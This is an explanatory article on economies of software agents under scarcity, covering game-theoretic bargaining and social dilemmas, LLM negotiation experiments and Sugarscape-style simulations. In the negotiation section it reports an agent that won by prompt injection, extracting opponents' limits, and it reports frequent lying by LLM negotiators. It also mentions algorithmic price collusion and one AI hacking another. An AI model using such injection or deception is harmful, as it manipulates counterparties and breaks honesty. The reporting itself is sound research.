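# Economies of artificial agents under scarcity: bargaining, conflict and cooperation

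## What is an economy of artificial agents, and what counts as scarcity?

An economy of artificial agents is a population of software agents that draw on the same limited resources, so that what one agent gets depends on what the others do. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue an objective, such as a thirty-line trading program or a large language model with access to a web browser. Such an economy can exist with or without prices and contracts.

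*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which many AI assistants, each working for a different user, depend on one online service that accepts only so many requests in a given time. An assistant can send requests as fast as its task allows or hold back so that the service stays available. If too many send at full speed, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants cannot identify or talk to each other, and they act too quickly for their users to approve each request. This is a game in the technical sense because it has players (the assistants), actions (full speed or restraint) and payoffs. A payoff is a number for how well an outcome serves an agent's objective, and here it might be work finished minus time lost.

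Caps of this kind are common. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets limits for each customer organization, according to its documentation page *Rate limits*, so all of a company's assistants draw on one allowance. The lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4,000 requests per minute. Forty assistants sending 50 requests a minute each would use half of that, and none would need to take the others into account. A hundred such assistants would need 5,000, and some of their requests would return an error. A resource is scarce when the agents together want more of it than is available, so scarcity depends on demand as much as on supply. It can also be very brief. The service may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one per second, in which case ten assistants that send requests in the same second would exceed it even if they send nothing for the rest of the minute.

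### Four kinds of scarce resource

What sort of game the agents face depends on what happens to the resource when someone uses it.

Sometimes a resource is fixed in amount, and whatever one agent takes is gone for the rest. Alongside its rate limits, Anthropic's service has a monthly spending cap, which is $500 on the lowest of its regular tiers. Once the cap is reached, usage normally pauses until the next month. If two assistants share that budget, the natural game to model their situation is bargaining over shares.

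A shared capacity serves a fixed number of users at a time and renews itself each round. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, gives the example of a hospital ward where monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators from different manufacturers transmit over one wireless channel. Using the channel now doesn't reduce its capacity later, and a slot that nobody uses is lost. The danger is overload, which happens when demand exceeds capacity in a round. In a scenario from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), five service agents request computing power from one server, and requests that are each reasonable can add up to more than it has. An agent in this position does best when it chooses differently from most of the others, so it has to predict what they will do.

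A shared stock, such as a fishery, is open to all and regrows at a rate that depends on how much is left. Willis and colleagues use a simple version. Suppose four agents harvest a forest of 16 units, and each can take 2 units (restraint) or 4 (intensive extraction). If all four show restraint, 8 units remain and grow back to 16. If two of them take 4, only 4 units remain, and the next round starts with 10. If all four take 4, nothing remains and the forest never grows back. Taking more now can therefore leave less to harvest later.

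Finally, an agent may hold something that another can take or destroy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) mentions one AI system hacking another to limit its resources. Each agent then has to split its effort between useful work and attack or defence. Since effort spent on fighting produces nothing, there is often a bargaining range, a set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. A cluster of computers is a shared capacity while its users respect the queue, but their shares become open to seizure once one user can cancel another's jobs.

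### Three kinds of agent, and how agents differ

Rule-based agents came first. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, trace simulations of interacting agents back to the 1970s and 1980s. The researcher writes a fixed rule and watches what a population of agents following it does, as in Sugarscape, a grid world from the 1990s whose inhabitants gather sugar. Such a simulation can show that a rule is enough to produce an outcome. If agents that follow a simple foraging rule exhaust their food, we can explain the result without assuming any greed or stupidity beyond the rule itself. The simulation cannot show whether an agent with a choice would adopt the rule, because the researcher put it there.

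Trained agents learn their behaviour by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, placed two such agents in a small grid world called Gathering, where they collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the rival for a while. The agents are rewarded for collecting apples but not for hitting each other, so if they come to fire often, they have learned to do so in that environment rather than been instructed to attack. The result depends on the learner as well as the environment, and another algorithm might have led to different behaviour. These agents treated each other as part of the environment, did not reason about what the other was learning, and used networks with two hidden layers of 32 units.

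Language-model agents, which use a large language model to make choices, are closest to the products companies now deploy. They bring habits from their training and can follow instructions in ordinary language, which also makes them sensitive to wording. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had 16 such agents send jobs to two simulated servers. One server had recovered from a failure, but the status report still listed it as down. In one test, every agent knew that recovery was possible. With a compact status report, 1.4% of the agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 tried the recovered server. With a longer report that gave the same capacity figures but marked them as delayed, 99.3% did. The payoffs were identical, so a researcher who tested only one report would have badly misjudged how willing this model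 is to explore.

Some experiments fall between these kinds. Willis and colleagues ask a language model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code that plays the game. This allows groups of hundreds and lets a developer read the strategy in advance, but the model cannot reconsider once play begins. Johnson gave small models (124 to 410 million parameters) recent demand figures, had them predict the next figure, and used outside code to convert each prediction into an action. The models did not choose the actions themselves, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a modern assistant would choose if asked to share.

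In a heterogeneous population the members differ in ways that matter to the game:

- Strength is how much an agent can take, defend or destroy.
- Patience is how much it cares about later rounds. A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, expresses the value of the next round relative to this one. At the 0.99 per step that Leibo and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. At 0.9 it would count for practically nothing.
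- Information covers both the resource and the rivals. Johnson's agents know neither the capacity nor how many others there are, and Ezaki and colleagues gave theirs capacity figures that were two rounds old.
- Aims can differ even between agents built on one model. Willis and colleagues asked each of their models for "selfish" strategies and for "collective" ones.
- The underlying model has no close human parallel. Many agents may be copies of one program, and copies that receive the same input tend to act alike.

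### Equilibrium, efficiency and three social dilemmas

Game theorists usually predict how agents with given payoffs will behave by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize. The proof defines an adjustment that shifts each player's probabilities towards any action that would give a higher payoff than the player's current strategy. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some combination of strategies unchanged, which means that no player has a better action to shift to.

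An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. The usual standard is efficiency. An outcome is efficient if no agent can be made better off without making another worse off. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the classic example of an equilibrium that is not efficient. Suppose two assistants share a service, and each can cooperate by holding back or defect by sending requests at full speed. In each cell, the first number is the payoff of the agent choosing the row.

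| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium and also the only inefficient outcome of the four. Even the outcome where one agent gets 5 and the other gets 0 is efficient, because the second can gain only if the first gets less. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, each agent needs to know only its own payoffs for this argument to work.

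In 1950, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds of a game of this form, and the players did not settle into constant defection. Nash argued that this did not contradict the prediction for a single round, because repeated play lets an agent reward or punish earlier moves.

The Prisoner's Dilemma belongs to a family called social dilemmas, in which agents have a reason to defect although all lose if all defect. Leibo and colleagues define the family with four letters: *R* is the reward for mutual cooperation, *P* the punishment for mutual defection, *T* the temptation payoff of a lone defector and *S* the "sucker" payoff of a lone cooperator. A game qualifies if *R* > *P*, *R* > *S* and 2*R* > *T* + *S*, and if at least one of two motives for defecting is present. The motives are greed (*T* > *R*, so exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating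 with it) and fear (*P* > *S*, so defecting is the safer reply to a defector). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. Greed without fear gives Chicken:

| Chicken | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two agents claim the same machine, and cooperating means giving way. Insisting is the better choice if the other agent gives way and the worse choice if it does not. Without randomizing, there are two equilibria, in which one agent insists and the other yields. Both are efficient, but each agent prefers the one in which the other yields. If they have no way to settle this, a third equilibrium is for each to insist with probability one half. Each then gets an average payoff of 2, and both insist a quarter of the time.

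Fear without greed gives the Stag Hunt:

| Stag Hunt | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A shared queue that works only if both agents use it has roughly this structure. Neither agent gains by defecting if the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, as *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* notes, because a lone cooperator gets the worst payoff. With these numbers, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the other agent is more than 50% likely to cooperate. Promises are of limited help because an agent that plans to defect still gets 3 instead of 1 if its partner cooperates, so it has reason to make the same promise.

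A solution to one of these games can fail in another. A convention about whose turn it is to yield solves Chicken, because the agent whose turn it is would do worse by refusing. The same convention fails in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because that agent would still gain by defecting.

Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that an agent facing a near-duplicate of itself, such as another copy of the same model, should cooperate even in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The duplicate will probably make the same choice, so the realistic outcomes are 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Philosophers dispute this argument because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Acting alike also helps only when the good outcome requires the same action from everyone. In another test by Ezaki and colleagues, nine agents with identical prompts learned that the recovered server was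 working. It could take six jobs and the other server two. In all 24 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 in which the agents also knew that the recovery would last, all nine chose the recovered server, leaving the other unused.

The agents' payoffs can also differ without removing the dilemma. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) applies the conditions to each agent separately, so one agent may have ten times as much at stake as the other and both still face greed and fear. A dilemma can arise even if only one agent is greedy. Suppose the first agent has the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and the second has those of the Stag Hunt. The second would cooperate if it expected the first to cooperate, but if it knows the first agent's payoffs, it expects defection and defects too. Each gets 1, whereas mutual cooperation would have given the first agent 3 and the second 4.

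### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and by how far their objectives coincide.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same objective. In one demonstration, two older language models had to clear the road for emergency vehicles, one after training on American driving conventions and the other on Indian ones. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

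They use "conflict" to mean any inefficient outcome among agents whose objectives partly overlap and partly clash. Examples include war, lawsuits, an exhausted fishery and mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They are less hopeful about conflict, because it comes from the agents' objectives, and more capable agents may pursue those objectives harder.

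The crowded server is hard to place in either category. Each agent had its own job to finish, which makes the result conflict by definition. But no agent benefited from the crowding, and any of them could have raised its chance of success from six in nine to certainty by switching servers. The crowding seems to result more from the agents' mechanical similarity than from clashing interests, and better reasoning about the other agents might well prevent it.

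Collusion is cooperation that harms someone outside the group. Two assistants that limit their requests and two sellers that avoid undercutting each other are both cooperating in the game-theoretic sense, but the sellers' customers pay higher prices as a result. When German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms around 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing sellers, according to research that Hammond and colleagues cite.

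## How do agents bargain over a scarce resource?

The two assistants that share their company's spending cap of $500 a month would both rather agree on a split than go without a deal. The split could depend on what each would get without a deal, or on how much each loses by waiting for one. Game theory has a model for each case, and another result explains why agents can miss a deal that would benefit both.

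### Nash's bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, reduced a negotiation to two things: the payoffs that the agents can reach by agreeing, and the disagreement point, which is what each gets if bargaining fails. He then set four conditions, or axioms, for a reasonable rule that picks the outcome:

- The outcome is efficient.
- Two agents in identical positions get identical payoffs (symmetry).
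- The units of payoff don't matter. Doubling every number on one agent's scale, or adding 10 to each, leaves the agreement the same.
- If some outcomes become unavailable but the one the rule picked is still there, the rule picks it again (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Only one rule satisfies all four. It picks the outcome with the largest product (u₁ − a₁)(u₂ − a₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs from the deal and a₁ and a₂ are the disagreement payoffs.

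The proof starts with the outcome that has the largest product and rescales both agents' payoffs so that the disagreement point becomes (0, 0) and this outcome becomes (1, 1). No available outcome can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between it and (1, 1) could give a larger product. A bigger problem that contains every pair of payoffs adding up to 2 or less is symmetric between the agents, so its solution is (1, 1) by efficiency and symmetry. Removing the extra outcomes leaves (1, 1) available, so by the last axiom it is also the solution of the original problem.

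If a dollar is worth the same to an agent however many it already has, the two factors in the product have a fixed sum, so the product is largest when they are equal. Each agent then gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, which is what remains after both disagreement payoffs. Suppose that without a deal the company gives the first assistant $100 and the second $50, and spends the rest elsewhere. The surplus is $350, so the assistants agree on $275 and $225. If the first assistant's fallback rises to $200, the surplus shrinks to $250 and the split becomes $325 and $175, so the first assistant gains $50 from a fallback it never uses. An agent's fallback can also be what it expects to win by fighting, so a stronger agent can get a larger share without a fight.

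An agent that fears running out gets a smaller share. Suppose neither assistant gets anything without a deal, and the second needs its first few dollars much more than later ones, so that its payoff is the square root of its money. The product of their payoffs is now largest when the first assistant gets two thirds of the money, about $333. The second gets less because it would lose more from a breakdown than it could gain by pressing for a larger share.

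The fourth axiom is the most disputed. Suppose the second assistant can't use more than $300, both value dollars equally and neither has a fallback. Nash's rule still gives each $250, because the limit removes only outcomes that the rule would not have selected. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) uses different axioms to derive another unique solution, in which each agent gets the same fraction of the most it could get. Here that fraction is 62.5%, so the first assistant gets $312.50 and the second gets $187.50. Whether an agent that can use less should also get less is partly a question of fairness.

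### Alternating offers and the cost of waiting

Nash's axioms don't describe how agents negotiate. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) describes a second approach, which is to model the negotiation itself as a game. Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) gives the classic model of this kind. Two agents take turns proposing how to divide a resource of size 1. The other agent either accepts, which ends the game, or rejects and makes its own proposal in the next round. The number of rounds is unlimited, but each agent values a given share less the later it receives it.

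Nash equilibrium doesn't narrow down the outcome of this game, because any split can be an equilibrium if one agent threatens to reject anything less and the other believes it. Rubinstein therefore looked for a perfect equilibrium, in which each agent would still want to follow its strategy at every point the game could reach. This rules out empty threats and leaves only one split.

Call the discount factors d₁ and d₂. Let x be the share that the first agent keeps whenever it proposes, and y the share that the second keeps whenever it proposes. If the second agent rejects an offer, it can have y a round later, which is worth d₂·y to it now. The first agent therefore offers exactly that much, so x = 1 − d₂·y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d₁·x. Putting the second equation into the first gives

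x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁·d₂).

With discount factors of 0.9 for the proposer and 0.8 for the other agent, the proposer gets 0.2/0.28, or about 71%. If the less patient agent proposes first, the more patient one still gets 64%. In both cases they agree in the first round, because each can work out how further bargaining would end.

Impatience can come from an agent's circumstances. If an agent's job has an even chance of failing each round it goes without the resource, its discount factor is about 0.5, and a proposer with a discount factor of 0.9 will leave it only 9%. So an agent about to run out gets the worst terms. Small gaps in patience matter too. If the proposer's discount factor is 0.99 and the other agent's is 0.98, the proposer gets 67%, because the other agent loses about twice as much per round of delay. If both are at 0.99, the split is close to the even one that Nash's solution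 gives two such agents with no fallback.

Rubinstein also considered agents that pay a fixed cost for each round, roughly as a language-model agent does when its owner pays for every message. A proposer whose cost is even slightly lower than the other agent's gets everything. Real negotiations seem unlikely to end that way, so the form of the waiting cost matters a great deal.

The prediction of instant agreement is also fragile. In Rubinstein's model, nothing happens while the agents disagree. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) have the agents play another game until they agree, as two assistants would if they kept crowding a service while negotiating over quotas. If the agents are patient enough, the negotiation can have several perfect equilibria, some with delayed agreement, even though both agents are fully rational and have complete information.

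### When neither side knows the other's limit

Suppose one agent has reserved an hour on a machine and another wants to buy that hour. It is worth $40 to the seller and $60 to the buyer, so any price in between benefits both, but each knows only its own figure. The buyer may hold out for a lower price by acting as if the hour were worth only $50 to it, and the seller may act as if it were worth $55. If neither gives way, they miss a deal that would have benefited both.

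*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that better rules can't fully solve this problem. The result covers any procedure, including haggling, mediation and auctions. If the two agents' values are independent and nobody can be sure in advance whether a trade is worthwhile, no procedure can bring about every beneficial trade unless it forces someone to take part or receives an outside subsidy. The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains that a procedure must give an agent the entire gain from trade to make it report its value truthfully, and doing this for both agents would take twice the gain that exists.

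Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100. Under the rules that maximize the expected gain, they trade only if the buyer's value is at least $25 above the seller's. This loses 44% of the beneficial trades but only 16% of the possible gain, because the lost trades are those with the smallest gains. The theorem also assumes that payoffs are linear in money. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped that assumption and found cases where fully efficient trade is possible.

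### Language models against the theory

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested Rubinstein's ideas on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. For up to ten rounds, a buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a payment. Both agents could see each other's discount factor in the prompt, but only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model played against itself. The theoretical benchmark adapts the alternating-offers model to a buyer with private information.

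| | Theory | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that end in a deal | 100% | 98.9% |
| Average number of rounds | 1.25 | 2.98 |
| Possible gain left after the cost of delay | 96% | 66% |
| Buyer's share, buyer at 0.4 and seller at 0.9 | 13% | 40% |
| Buyer's share, buyer at 0.9 and seller at 0.4 | 91% | 71% |

Patience moved the split in the direction Rubinstein's formula predicts, but only about two fifths as far. Going first hardly mattered. Buyers got 54% when they opened and 53% when they didn't, whereas the formula gives the opener an advantage of about eight percentage points on average at these discount factors. The experimental conditions together explained only 15% of the variation in the split, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained share.

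People also tend to avoid lopsided splits. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* reports a bias towards refusing inequitable offers among human players with unequal discount factors. Language models may have learned a similar norm from human writing, but Liang and Xu's design can't be used to determine whether they did.

The results fit Nash's symmetry axiom poorly. When one model plays both sides, the labels "buyer" and "seller" shouldn't favour either copy, but the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models, and it reached 91% when Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself. All three averages cover the same mix of patience settings, so patience can't explain the differences. These negotiations didn't test Nash's main prediction, that a better fallback brings a better deal, because both fallbacks were zero.

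An agent's patience in such a test is a discount factor written in its prompt, so its owner can choose a number that differs from the true one. Under Rubinstein's formula, overstating patience should win a larger share. Among sellers whose true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did earn most when told 0.9. But when the true figure was 0.9, five of the nine models did better as buyers with a lower number, possibly because agents told to hurry waste fewer rounds. Models also differ in patience without any such instruction. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) measured this by finding the yearly interest rate that best explained each model's choices between earlier and later payments.

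### Stronger against weaker models

A stronger model usually gets a better price from a weaker one. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had agents bargain over electronics, vehicles and houses, with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides as the baseline. Replacing the seller with a weaker model lowered the price by 7% to 14%, while replacing the buyer with one raised it by only 1% to 2%. Because a seller has costs to cover, a 14% lower price cuts profit by more than 14%. The comparison uses only 39 cases that every pairing completed, and with an average price of $1.4 million, houses must dominate it.

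*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger tournament of 15,000 negotiations. Each of five models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Neither agent knew the other's price limit, and the seller posted the first price. OpenAI's o3 captured 47% of the surplus as a buyer and 77% as a seller. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 24% as a buyer, but only 12% when the seller was o3.

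Agents may get different bargaining results because their skill differs or because their opponents do. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ruled out the second explanation by having 13 language-model agents bargain with the same simulated counterpart, a program whose hidden limit and behaviour the researchers had set. The leading models closed nearly every possible deal but still differed in how much of the surplus they won.

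General ability doesn't fully predict which agent gets the larger share, though. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship at the time, with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The buyer got 52% of the surplus when GPT-5.2 was buying and 35% when it was selling, so the stronger model gained in both roles. They note the same pattern in a marketplace where Anthropic employees' agents traded real belongings. But in matches between flagships from three companies, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller, while Gemini 3 Pro got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Gemini typically opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus, while Qwen3-Max as a seller tended to ask for its cost plus a margin in response.

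Added software can narrow the gap between weaker and stronger models in bargaining. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer with several terms. The two sides had different priorities, so they could increase their joint gain by trading concessions. Pairs of business students reached 87% of the largest possible joint gain on average, two copies of GPT-5 reached 96%, and two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 75%. Adding software that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round raised Gemini 2.5 Flash to 86%, but GPT-5 only to 97%.

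### Which tactics pay

In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 as a seller opened at about three times its cost, while the other four models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any of them. As a buyer, o3 conceded the least. Although Gemini 2.5 Flash as a buyer gave up two thirds of its remaining bargaining room in each round, it ended with both the smallest share and the fewest deals. The tournament included only five models, and each differed in several habits, so it can't show which habit caused these results.

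*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that opening offers matter. The final terms followed the opening offers more than either side's priorities, even though the agents were told what the other side valued. The agents understood this information early and accurately, but it did not reliably get them better deals. They conceded what the other side wanted without consistently asking for something valuable in return. Requiring them to state what they wanted for each concession made single moves look shrewder but did not make the agreements more efficient.

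In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the agents played about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with warm, friendly prompts reached more deals, and they earned more overall when there were several issues to trade. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents got less and dominant ones got more, so warmth helps most when the main risk is reaching no deal.

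The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, writing messages that the other model mistakes for instructions. It got its opponents to reveal what they might offer, then pressed them whenever they proposed less. Opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4% on that measure, so it lost the overall prize. The overall winner focused on preparation and on protecting its own plans from such attacks. Ordinary lying was common in Zhu, Cui and colleagues' negotiations, with lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.2.

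### Missed deals and bad deals

Agents miss fewer deals than one might expect from the theory of private information. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, 2% to 14% of the negotiations that could have benefited both sides failed, depending on the model and its role. Vaccaro and colleagues used an older model that did worse, and even the overall winner failed to reach agreement in 19% of its negotiations. These failure rates are all well below the 44% in Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, though the comparison is rough because the values had different distributions.

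One likely reason is that the theorem concerns agents that fully exploit their private information, and many language models reveal theirs. In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' experiments, buyers were instructed not to reveal their budget unless necessary. Sellers often asked for it early, and many buyers disclosed it. Some of those buyers then paid more than the list price. Larger budgets also made buyers less persistent, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest.

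Agents also accept deals that are worse than no deal, which neither Nash's nor Rubinstein's theory allows. Liang and Xu told agents to refuse any contract that would lose them money. When each model played against itself, the flagships always obeyed, but in the weakest tier 19% of negotiations ended in a loss for one side. Most of these involved two models that don't reason step by step before answering. The 1,440 matches between different companies' flagships produced three loss-making deals, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. Hard bargaining makes such mistakes more likely. In a third of Bergemann and colleagues' listings, no price could suit both sides, so the right outcome was no deal. When o3 was the buyer in these cases, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time.

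## Do artificial agents learn to trade?

Bargaining models start with two agents that already know what each could sell to the other. In a larger economy, agents first have to gather or make something, keep it instead of consuming it, and find a partner who wants it. Researchers have looked for this behavior in economies of rule-based agents since the 1990s, later in those of trained agents, and in 2026 in a simulated town run by language models.

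### Sugarscape

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell described Sugarscape, the best-known economy of rule-based agents, in their book *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996). Sugarscape is a grid of about 2,500 cells, each with its own maximum amount of sugar. The richest cells form two "mountains" in opposite corners. In the standard version, a harvested cell regrows one unit of sugar per step until it is full.

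Agents differ in vision (how many cells away they can see) and metabolism (how much sugar they burn per step). At each step, an agent looks along the four main directions, moves to the unoccupied cell with the most sugar, or the nearest such cell if several tie, collects all the sugar there and burns the amount set by its metabolism. The remaining sugar is its wealth, and the agent dies if this reaches zero. As Tyson (1997) explained in *Artificial Societies*, vision and metabolism stay fixed for life while wealth changes.

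With only this rule, most agents end up on the mountains. The Economist called the behaviour "boringly predictable" and noted that only a few very short-sighted agents get left out. To study the distribution of wealth, Epstein and Axtell gave agents a maximum age and replaced each one that died with a new random agent, a set-up that *Simulation of emergence in artificial societies* (2021) also describes. *Agent-Based Models in Social Physics* (2018) reports that such a run starts with a broad middle class and few rich or poor agents, and then becomes unequal. The inequality also appears with other metabolic rates or starting amounts of sugar.

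Small differences between agents are enough to skew the distribution because they add up. If two agents each collect 4 units per step, one that burns 1 saves 3 per step, while one that burns 4 never saves anything. An agent that sees further also finds full cells more often. Agents in this version don't cheat, trade or inherit, so unequal traits, unequal starting places and time are enough to explain the skew.

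### One exchange, step by step

To make trade possible, Epstein and Axtell added a second good, spice, which grows on separate mountains. An agent dies when it runs out of either good. In one later implementation, *Multi-Level Mesa* (2019), each agent burns between one and six units of each good per step and starts with 25 to 50 units. Agents now move to the cell that would most improve their welfare, a measure that gives more weight to the good they burn faster, and then trade with the agents they meet.

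Mesa's *Sugarscape Constant Growback Model with Traders*, a version written for a Python simulation library, follows the book's trade rule:

1. Each agent works out its marginal rate of substitution, or MRS, which is the amount of spice that one more unit of sugar is worth to it. To get this figure, it divides the number of steps its spice would last by the number of steps its sugar would last.
2. If the two rates are equal, there is nothing to gain and the agents don't trade. Otherwise the agent with the higher rate buys sugar and pays in spice.
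3. The price, in units of spice per unit of sugar, is the geometric mean of the two rates: p = √(MRS₁ × MRS₂).
4. If p is above 1, the agents swap p units of spice for one unit of sugar. If it is below 1, they swap one unit of spice for 1/p units of sugar.
5. The swap goes ahead only if it makes both agents better off and doesn't reverse which of them values sugar more. They repeat the procedure until a swap would fail this test.

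Suppose two agents each consume one unit of each good per step. The first has 5 sugar and 20 spice, so its MRS is 20/5 = 4. The second has 20 of each, so its MRS is 1. The price is √(4 × 1) = 2, so the first agent gives the second 2 spice for 1 sugar. After the trade, the first agent has 6 sugar and 18 spice, and its MRS falls to 3. The second has 19 sugar and 22 spice, and its MRS rises to about 1.16.

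With equal metabolisms, welfare in this model is the square root of the product of sugar and spice. The first trade raises the first agent's welfare from 10 to 10.4 and the second's from 20 to 20.4. The agents can trade twice more, at prices of about 1.86 and 1.75. A fourth trade would leave the second agent valuing sugar more than the first does, so they stop. The first agent could have survived only five steps on its original sugar, and after three trades it has enough for eight.

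This rule leaves out most of what makes bargaining hard. Agents calculate their rates honestly and the formula sets the price, so nobody can bluff, hold out or misjudge a partner's limit. This rules out the problem Myerson and Satterthwaite described, in which deals are lost to private information. *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems* (2026), a study of pollution limits, still has agents trade at the same geometric mean.

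Epstein and Axtell found that trade increased the number of agents the land could support. An agent with plenty of sugar and almost no spice would starve on its own, but now it could trade sugar for spice. Trade also made wealth more unequal, probably in part because it kept some agents alive without making them rich.

In the simplest runs, the market settled on one price. When Epstein and Axtell let agents be born, die and change their tastes, prices kept varying from one exchange to the next, and agents missed some gains from trade. Agents trade only with those they can see, so the outcome for the whole population can be inefficient even when every trade benefits both sides.

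### Trade and combat as optional rules

Trade is one of many rules that a researcher can switch on. Others cover seasons, pollution, reproduction, inheritance, lending, disease and culture. An agent's culture is a string of zeros and ones that neighbours copy from each other, and the more common digit determines which of two tribes the agent belongs to.

The combat rule lets an agent move onto a cell held by a poorer member of the other tribe. The agent kills the occupant and collects the cell's sugar plus the victim's wealth, up to a limit set by the researcher. It avoids any cell where a richer enemy within sight could retaliate. Because an agent's strength is its wealth, each victory makes the next one easier. One tribe could wipe out the other if the prize had no limit, while a low limit could leave the two facing each other along a front for a long time.

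Later users of Sugarscape have often left combat out. The guided scenarios in *Complex Systems-Sugarscape*, a teaching version from the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science at the University of Leicester, include trade, loans and disease but not combat. Whether agents trade or kill therefore depends on which rules are switched on, and an agent never weighs trading for spice against attacking its owner.

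### How trained agents came to barter

Rule-based agents trade because they are programmed to. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents that start out acting at random would learn to trade. The agents live in Fruit Market, a grid world with apple and banana trees. Half are Apple Farmers, who harvest apples immediately but have only a 5% chance per step of harvesting bananas from a tree. They get 8 points of reward for eating a banana and 1 for an apple. Banana Farmers have the opposite harvesting abilities and rewards.

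Agents can advertise offers such as "3 apples for 2 bananas", with up to three of each fruit. If two agents within four cells of each other have compatible offers, the program automatically swaps the fruit in a single step. Sixteen separate agents learned in this world, ten at a time, over about 800,000 episodes each.

The agents learned to trade, with each group specializing in the fruit it harvested well and eating mostly the other. When the two kinds of tree were equally common, the agents settled on 3 apples for 3 bananas. When apple trees were twice as common, they settled on 3 apples for 2 bananas. The payoffs did not force these prices, because even the worst available price was better for both sides than eating their own produce. Over a wider range of conditions, the scarcer fruit generally became more expensive.

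Production followed the theory less well. Higher apple prices led agents to harvest only slightly more apples, because walking to more trees took so little effort that they were already harvesting nearly all they could. Johanson and colleagues also tried raising demand directly, by multiplying the Banana Farmers' reward for apples by up to five. They expected these agents to outbid each other, but neither the price of apples nor the number harvested rose.

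### Local prices and merchants

Prices could also differ from place to place, depending on where fruit grew and how easily agents could move. One map had an apple-rich region on one side, a banana-rich region on the other and a mixed region in between. When agents could walk anywhere, they carried fruit towards the middle, and one apple traded for one banana across the map. Thin walls that blocked walking but allowed trade produced two prices, roughly 3 apples for 2 bananas at one border and 2 apples for 3 bananas at the other. When the walls were too thick to trade across, the price became 3 apples for 1 banana on the apple side and 1 apple for 3 bananas on the banana side. Even without walls, two prices emerged when the middle region had only a tenth of its usual trees, and almost all trade happened in the two outer regions.

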